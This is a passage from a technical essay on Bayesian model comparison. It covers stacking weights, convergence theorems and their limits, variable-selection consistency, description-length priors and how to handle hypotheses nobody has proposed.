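If none of the listed models is true, Bayesian weights usually still converge on one of them as data accumulate, and that model may be a poor description of the world. Stacking instead chooses the combination of models that predicts best. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari, Daniel Simpson and Gelman developed a Bayesian version in 2018. For each observation, the analyst finds the probability that each model gives it after being fitted to all the other observations. The analyst then chooses weights wₖ, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

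Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | Mₖ, all other observations))

Suppose two models have no unknown parameters. Model A gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 60 observations and 0.2 to each of another 40, while model B does the reverse. With equal prior weights, the posterior odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, in favour of A, and no ordinary change of prior would affect A's dominance. Stacking gives A a weight of 2/3 and B 1/3. This combination predicts better than A alone, since the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the observations is 0.51, compared with 0.46 for A.

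Stacking does not use prior model weights, and parameter priors affect it only through the models' predictions. If two models differ only in how wide their already wide parameter priors are, their predictions are almost identical, so the model with the wider priors does not receive the penalty that a Bayes factor would give it.

In return, the analyst can no longer interpret the weights as probabilities that the models are true. The method also relies on past observations to represent future ones. If none of several hundred people tested has a rare disease, leaving them out one at a time is a poor test of how well the models predict the disease. And when many models predict about equally well, chance differences between the observations can determine which models look best.

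### When the order affects a decision

An unstable ranking matters only if some action depends on which hypothesis ranks first. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the causal variant in the six-variant region but can test only a few variants. The table gives the probability that the causal variant is among those tested.

| Variants tested | Equal prior weights | Variant 3 favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
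| 3 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A laboratory that can test four variants should choose the same four under either prior, so it does not need to settle which of them ranks first. With money for only one test, the prior determines which variant to choose. With money for two, testing variants 1 and 3 gives up 0.15 in the chance of success if equal weights are right, whereas testing 1 and 2 gives up 0.51 if the functional prior is right. A laboratory unsure about the prior therefore has good reason to test 1 and 3.

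The loss from a wrong choice depends on the gap between the hypotheses' probabilities, so near ties are often harmless. But as the laboratory's choice shows, the analyst has to calculate the loss under each plausible prior, because two hypotheses that are nearly tied under one prior may be far apart under another.

An analysis can be adequate for one decision but not for another. In the bird example, a regulator able to restrict all three pesticides needs only their combined probability, which hardly differs between the original two priors. If the law allows a ban on only one, the regulator must choose between A, the most probable of the three with the ecologist's prior, and C, the most probable with the colleague's. That choice requires either evidence that distinguishes the two pesticides or a reason to prefer one prior.

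## Whether more evidence makes the prior irrelevant

Enough evidence can make the prior irrelevant, and this is a common defence of Bayesian methods. Several theorems support it, but each relies on conditions that often fail when there are many hypotheses.

### What the theorems guarantee

Leonard Savage gave a simple version of the convergence result in 1954. Suppose the list of hypotheses is finite, one of them is true, and the true one has a positive prior weight. Suppose also that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that each hypothesis gives a different distribution. Then, as observations accumulate, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis approaches one with probability one.

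The proof uses the law of large numbers. For the true hypothesis T and a rival R,

ln(P(T | y) ÷ P(R | y)) = ln(P(T) ÷ P(R)) + Σᵢ ln(p(yᵢ | T) ÷ p(yᵢ | R))

The first term on the right is the prior's contribution, which stays fixed. Each observation adds to the sum, and the average addition is

D = Σ p(y | T) × ln(p(y | T) ÷ p(y | R))

where this sum runs over the possible values of one observation. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed prior odds.

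Joseph Doob's theorem, set out in detail in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020), covers any hypothesis whose truth an endless series of observations would settle. It does not require independent observations or a finite list of hypotheses. The analyst's probability for such a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the analyst's own prior gives a total probability of zero. The theorem assumes that the analyst updates by Bayes' rule and that the prior is countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

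"Probability zero" here is the analyst's own judgement, which may be wrong. But the guarantee is stronger for a hypothesis with a positive prior weight w. If failure has probability f when that hypothesis is true, the analyst's prior must give failure a probability of at least w × f. The prior gives failure probability zero and w is positive, so f must be zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts in 1962. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, state it as follows. Let Q be the true distribution of the data and P the analyst's. If P gives a positive probability to every event that has one under Q, then with Q-probability one

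the largest difference |P(A | data so far) − Q(A | data so far)| over all events A → 0

The condition holds whenever the true hypothesis is on the list with a positive weight, however small. Two analysts who give positive weights to the same hypotheses therefore eventually make nearly the same forecasts if one of those hypotheses is true. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

### How much evidence a disagreement costs

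The formula for the log odds gives the typical time. Suppose each observation favours the truth over its closest rival by 0.01 nats on average, where a nat is a unit of evidence equal to about 1.44 bits. If one analyst's prior odds for the truth are a hundred times lower than another's, the first analyst needs

ln(100) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 460

further observations to reach the same posterior odds. At this rate, overcoming prior odds of a billion to one takes about 2,100 observations.

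The table applies the formula to a biased coin whose rival is a fair one.

| True chance of heads | Nats per toss | Tosses to offset a hundredfold difference in prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 230 |
| 0.57 | 0.0098 | 470 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.000002 | 2.3 million |

Halving the difference between two coins' chances of heads roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed to tell them apart. The hypotheses in a longer list are often closer together, and telling them apart can take far more data than overcoming their smaller prior weights. Going from a hundred evenly spaced values for the chance of heads to a thousand adds only 2.3 nats to the evidence needed to overcome a small prior weight, but telling neighbouring values apart then takes about a hundred times as many tosses.

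These figures are averages, and by chance the analyst may need many more tosses. With the 0.57 coin, the results of 470 tosses favour the fair coin about 6% of the time. To be 95% sure of offsetting the hundredfold difference, the analyst would need about 1,300 tosses.

An analyst who wants forecasts may not need to wait for evidence to eliminate the rival hypotheses, because the rivals that take longest to eliminate make nearly the same predictions as the true hypothesis. The wait matters more when the aim is to rank explanations.

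### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

If two hypotheses give the same distribution for all possible data, D is zero and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) gives the example of someone who hears the results of coin tosses and wants to know both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but provide no evidence about the denomination.

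When the remaining hypotheses about a coin all make the same forecasts, even endless tosses would not settle which one is true, so Doob's theorem does not apply. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins still does. Two analysts can therefore agree about every future toss while permanently disagreeing about what kind of coin it is. Resolving their disagreement requires a different kind of observation, such as weighing the coin.

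Another failure occurs when none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it does so 60% of the time, which are equally wrong. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.41, so they follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the log odds are typically about 40 from where they started, which makes one of the two false hypotheses nearly certain. Which one wins is mostly a matter of luck. The prior is almost irrelevant by then, because a hundredfold change in the prior odds would alter the winner only about 5% of the time.

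### A list that grows with the data

In variable selection, the hardest models to rule out are those that add a useless variable to the true model. They can match the true model's predictions exactly, so D provides no steady gain in evidence against them, and with g = 1/n the penalty against them grows only as √n. Offsetting a hundredfold disagreement in prior odds therefore takes 10,000 times as much data, which for economists with data on 72 countries would mean 720,000 countries.

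Larger data sets also tend to come with more candidate variables. Moreno, Girón and Casella (2015), in *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows*, studied what happens when the number of candidates k grows in proportion to nᵇ. They asked whether the posterior weight of the true model approaches one, a property called consistency. For a true model of fixed size, the answer depended on the model prior:

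- With equal weights, or any other fixed inclusion rate, the posterior is consistent if b is below one half and inconsistent if b is above it.
- With the Jeffreys model prior, it is consistent for every b up to 1.

The results were the same for all three parameter priors in the study, so the weights on the models made the difference.

Their approximations show why. Models that lack a real variable soon become negligible. A model that adds j useless variables to the truth has about n^(−j/2) times its marginal likelihood. If the true model has d variables, there are C(k − d, j) such models. With equal weights, summing over all of them gives the true model a posterior weight of about

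(1 + 1/√n)^(−(k − d))

The Jeffreys prior gives each larger model less weight, which largely cancels the growth in their number. The true model's posterior weight is then about

(1 − 1/√n)^(d + 1)

which does not depend on k. The table uses 10,000 observations and a true model with three variables.

| Candidate variables | Weight of true model, equal prior weights | Weight of true model, Jeffreys prior |
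|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.96 |

These weights are somewhat too high, because the approximation ignores useless variables that happen to match the noise. But the approximation still explains the threshold at one half, because with equal prior weights, the true model loses posterior probability to larger models unless √n grows faster than k.

The Jeffreys prior's success depends on the true model staying the same size while n grows. If the number of real variables grows in proportion to n, the parameter prior can lead the analysis to the wrong model, whatever the model weights. With g = 1/n, the Bayes factor eventually favours the model with no variables over the true one, however strong the real effects are.

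Other parameter priors fail only when the real effects are too weak. Suppose there are two observations for each real variable. According to Moreno and colleagues' formulas, a common prior that treats g as uncertain still favours the empty model if the real variables explain less than about 63% of the variation in the outcome. The threshold is about 27% for the intrinsic prior, which becomes narrower as a model gains variables. Moreno, Serrano-Pérez and Torres-Ruiz (2025) compared a wider set of priors in *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* and found that none was consistent for every true model when the number of variables grows as fast as the number of observations.

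The 2025 paper also reports that the hyper-g/n prior fails when no variable matters, even for a fixed number of variables. This claim contradicts an earlier proof by Bayarri and colleagues and appears to be mistaken. With one useless variable, the Bayes factor in favour of including it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This is consistent with Ley and Steel's simulations, in which the correct model's probability under this prior approached one as the data grew.

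Consistency is possible even when candidate variables far outnumber observations, but it requires priors designed for that purpose. *Bayesian variable selection with shrinking and diffusing priors* (2014) proves it for cases where the number of candidates grows almost exponentially with the sample size, using parameter priors that also change with the sample size. According to the paper, the first proofs for more variables than observations had appeared only very recently. The paper applies the method to measurements of 22,575 genes in 60 mice.

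### More variables than observations

With 41 observations, a regression with 41 or more variables can usually fit any outcome exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. If there are thousands of candidate variables, almost every possible model includes at least 41 of them.

In an unfinished draft, *Bayesian variable selection in high dimensional problems without assumptions on prior model*, Berger, García-Donato and colleagues (2016) took real measurements of 8,408 genes from a brain cancer study and simulated an outcome that depended on four of them. Their parameter prior gives every model with at least as many variables as observations a Bayes factor of exactly 1 against the model with no variables. The data therefore leave the odds among these models unchanged, and the draft treats the models as uninformed.

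With 41 observations, the data inform fewer than one model in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If every model had equal prior weight, the informed models would have to fit more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ times better on average than the rest to matter. The Jeffreys prior, which the draft uses, gives the informed models about 0.5% of the prior weight, because they account for 41 of the 8,409 possible sizes. This makes learning possible, as the table shows.

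| Observations | Posterior weight of uninformed models | Inclusion probability, strongest gene | Average for irrelevant genes | Most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 0.002 | The two strongest genes |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 | The two strongest genes |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | Two irrelevant genes |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No genes and all genes, tied |

With 41 observations, the informed models had an average Bayes factor of about 50,000, enough to overcome their small prior weight. With 10 observations, the posterior was almost the same as the prior. The strongest gene had a higher inclusion probability with 20 observations than with 30, but only because the uninformed models, which include about half of all genes, still dominated at 20.

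The results come from a single simulated outcome, and even with 41 observations the two weaker genes had inclusion probabilities of 0.15 and 0.002. Still, the results suggest that an analyst with more variables than observations should report how much posterior weight lies on models that the data cannot inform, because inclusion probabilities alone combine those models with the rest.

### Whether convergence makes Bayesians arrogant

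Belot has a different objection to the convergence theorems. Under Doob's conditions, a Bayesian must be certain of eventually reaching the truth, even on questions where failure is typical in one mathematical sense.

Suppose an analyst sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether it eventually becomes constant. No finite stretch of digits can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would make the probability of "yes" at least one half and another would make it less than one half.

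For any such prior, an opponent can show the analyst digits that raise the probability to one half or more, then digits that lower it below one half, and repeat this forever, so that the analyst never settles on an answer. Belot proves that sequences with this effect are typical in the topological sense, meaning that the sequences on which the analyst succeeds form a meagre set, which topologists usually treat as negligibly small. Yet by Doob's theorem, the analyst's prior gives the sequences that cause failure a total probability of zero.

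Belot accepts that every method, Bayesian or not, fails on some sequences, but objects that a Bayesian is not allowed to admit any chance of failing. Belot considers this a liability in a theory of rational belief.

Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Savage and Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the subject, did not require countable additivity. Gong and colleagues explain that without it, an analyst can give positive probability to failing. Elga constructs a case in which that probability is one. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later described priors that give positive probability to failure whenever failure is typical in Belot's sense.

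Gong and colleagues doubt that such priors are modest in any useful sense. Some are deceptive, meaning that the analyst's probability for a false hypothesis can converge to 1. This certainty feels the same as certainty in a true hypothesis and affects decisions in the same way. Even an analyst who admitted at the start that this might happen would later act with complete confidence.

Countably additive priors can also be deceptive, but only on sequences to which they give probability zero. Many common priors for coin tosses give probability one to the proportion of heads settling to a limit. If the proportion instead drifts up and down forever, an analyst using such a prior remains certain that it will settle.

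In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger (2015) keeps countable additivity and questions Belot's argument instead. Nobody can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every question, because there are uncountably many sequences and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Closed-mindedness can also be reasonable. For example, someone who believes that a coin has a fixed bias, and has seen it land both ways, can be certain that the results will not eventually become constant.

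Huttegger also denies that a set's topological size indicates how probable it should be, since a meagre set can have probability one. The main reply is that nobody observes an infinite sequence, which is only a convenient stand-in for a very long finite one. An analyst who has made all the observations that a claim is about knows whether the claim is true, and it is not arrogant to expect this.

That reply works well for claims about a finite number of observations, but no finite number can settle the claims in Belot's examples. Huttegger later accepted, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the idea that some hypotheses will always be beyond the reach of a finite investigation, and proposed a nonstandard form of probability for them.

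This dispute matters little when the hypotheses form a list, each has a positive prior weight, and they make different predictions. If one of them is true, the probability that the analyst fails to converge on it in the long run is zero according to that hypothesis, not just according to the analyst's prior. Belot's warning matters more when an analyst cites convergence to defend a prior, because the convergence theorems assume that the prior has not ruled out the truth.

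### Infinite lists and description length

An infinite list of hypotheses cannot all get equal weight, because the weights must sum to 1. Equal positive weights would sum to infinity, and if probability is countably additive, zero weights would sum to zero. The weights therefore have to shrink toward zero along the list, and the principle of indifference does not determine how to order the hypotheses or how fast their weights should shrink.

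The prior can greatly change how many observations a hypothesis needs. Suppose the weight of the i-th hypothesis is 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The hundredth hypothesis starts at about 1 in 10,000. If each observation adds 0.01 nats of evidence in its favor, it needs about 920 observations to reach even odds against the rest. If each weight is instead half the one before, it needs about 6,900 observations.

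A well-known proposal, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, sets the order and the speed together. The analyst writes each hypothesis as a computer program in a chosen language and gives it a weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one.

The weights depend on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than the grue hypothesis written out in full. In a language with basic words for grue and its opposite, "bleen", the green hypothesis is longer because it has to mention the date.

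A program in one general-purpose programming language can run in another if a translator is placed in front of it, so the lengths of a hypothesis's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. This limit is the same for every hypothesis, but it can be large. If each direction needs a translator of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), the prior odds between two hypotheses can differ by up to 2,000 bits from one language to the other. If each observation provides 0.01 nats of evidence, offsetting that difference would take about 139,000 observations.

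Defenders reply that some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable. Under any prior, at most nine hypotheses can each have more than 10% of the weight, and only a finite number can exceed any other positive threshold. Hypotheses with very long descriptions must therefore have low weights, whatever language is used to describe them. This is correct, but it does not rank hypotheses with descriptions of ordinary length, which are the ones scientists usually compare.

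A better defence is that the prior can do only limited harm to predictions. If the true hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−L), the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses always assigns the data at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns them. The total log loss of the analyst's forecasts therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most L bits, however long the data run. A poor choice of language raises L, but the excess loss remains finite. The same bound holds for any positive prior weight w, with log₂(1/w) in place of L.

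The objection is that a finite loss can still exceed all the available evidence. An analyst can also make any favourite hypothesis short by giving it a one-word name. A reasonable check on a ranking is to compare the evidence with the difference in description length. A hypothesis that leads by 50 bits under one description language still leads under any other that changes the difference in length by fewer than 50 bits.

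Even an infinite list of hypotheses leaves some out. If a computer can calculate a prior's forecast for each digit of a sequence, another program can produce a sequence by always choosing the digit with the lower forecast probability. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 to show that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem only because no computer can calculate it exactly, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it.

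### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

In science, the true hypothesis is often missing from the list because nobody has proposed it yet. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 reserving some probability for a catch-all, the claim that every hypothesis on the list is false.

The marginal likelihood of the catch-all is hard to determine because it averages the probability of the data under every unlisted hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' prior probabilities, and nobody knows what those hypotheses are. The odds between two listed hypotheses, and therefore their order, do not depend on this number, but their actual probabilities do. Suppose the catch-all has a prior probability of 1%. If the data are 1,000 times as probable under the catch-all as they are on average under the listed hypotheses, the catch-all's posterior probability is 91%, and the listed hypotheses share the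 remaining 9%.

A small prior is therefore not enough reason to leave out the catch-all. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) illustrate this in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about how it was filled. Theory A has a prior probability of 1/2, theory B 1/4, and so on down to theory Z, with about 15 in a billion. Under theory Z, every ball is labeled Z, while under each of the other theories only one ball is.

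Someone then draws a ball labelled Z. The probability of theory A falls from one half to about 3 in 100 million. An analyst who had dropped the last three theories as negligible would leave it at one half.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring very improbable theories is safe only if at least one theory in the calculation gives the evidence a reasonably high probability, or if all the ignored theories give it a low one. The first condition is seldom met for detailed data. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and someone could always propose a hypothesis that predicts the sequence exactly. Ignoring such hypotheses is sensible only if their prior probabilities are even smaller than 10⁻³⁰.

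The same problem affects rules that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 for adding new hypotheses during an investigation. In one version, each new hypothesis takes part of the catch-all's prior weight, and the analyst then scores it on all the data so far. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this version can prevent convergence to the true hypothesis even after someone has proposed it.

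In one example, a coin is fair and the hypotheses already include a fair coin. From time to time, someone proposes a new hypothesis that fits every past toss perfectly but makes a biased forecast for the next one. Each new hypothesis gets half the prior weight of the one before, so their total stays within the reserve of prior probability set aside for them. But a hypothesis's perfect record can outweigh its small prior. If the reserve is one half and the other hypotheses give each recent toss a probability of one half, the tenth new hypothesis can distort the forecast once 13 tosses have passed since the ninth. If such proposals keep coming at long enough intervals, the forecasts never settle at one half.

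Their solution, which they call forward-looking, works as follows.

1. The analyst reserves a fixed amount of prior weight for the catch-all, such as 0.20.
2. Until someone proposes a new hypothesis, the analyst compares only the listed ones, in the usual way.
3. A new hypothesis receives part of the reserve, such as 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for later ones.
4. For the data already seen, the analyst gives the newcomer the same score as the analyst's own past forecasts. Only new data can then raise or lower its standing.

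In this example, the new hypothesis enters with 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%, of the weight on the list. Because the reserve is limited and new hypotheses gain no advantage from old data, a stream of false proposals cannot keep distorting the forecasts. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the analyst's forecast for the next observation converges with probability one to the true probability. They believe that forecasts about the more distant future also converge, but have not proved it.

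The drawback of the forward-looking rule is that a new hypothesis gets no credit for explaining what people already knew. Albert Einstein's general relativity accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and most physicists count this as strong evidence for it. If each observation favours a new and true hypothesis over the existing ones by 0.01 nats, 10,000 old observations would favour it by 100 nats. An analyst following the rule sets these observations aside, so a new hypothesis that starts with a probability of 6% needs about 280 new observations to reach even odds.

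That drawback is hard to justify when the proposer did not use the old data to construct the hypothesis, because the hypothesis could not have been tailored to fit them. A milder rule would discount only the data the proposer used, but Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof does not cover this rule.
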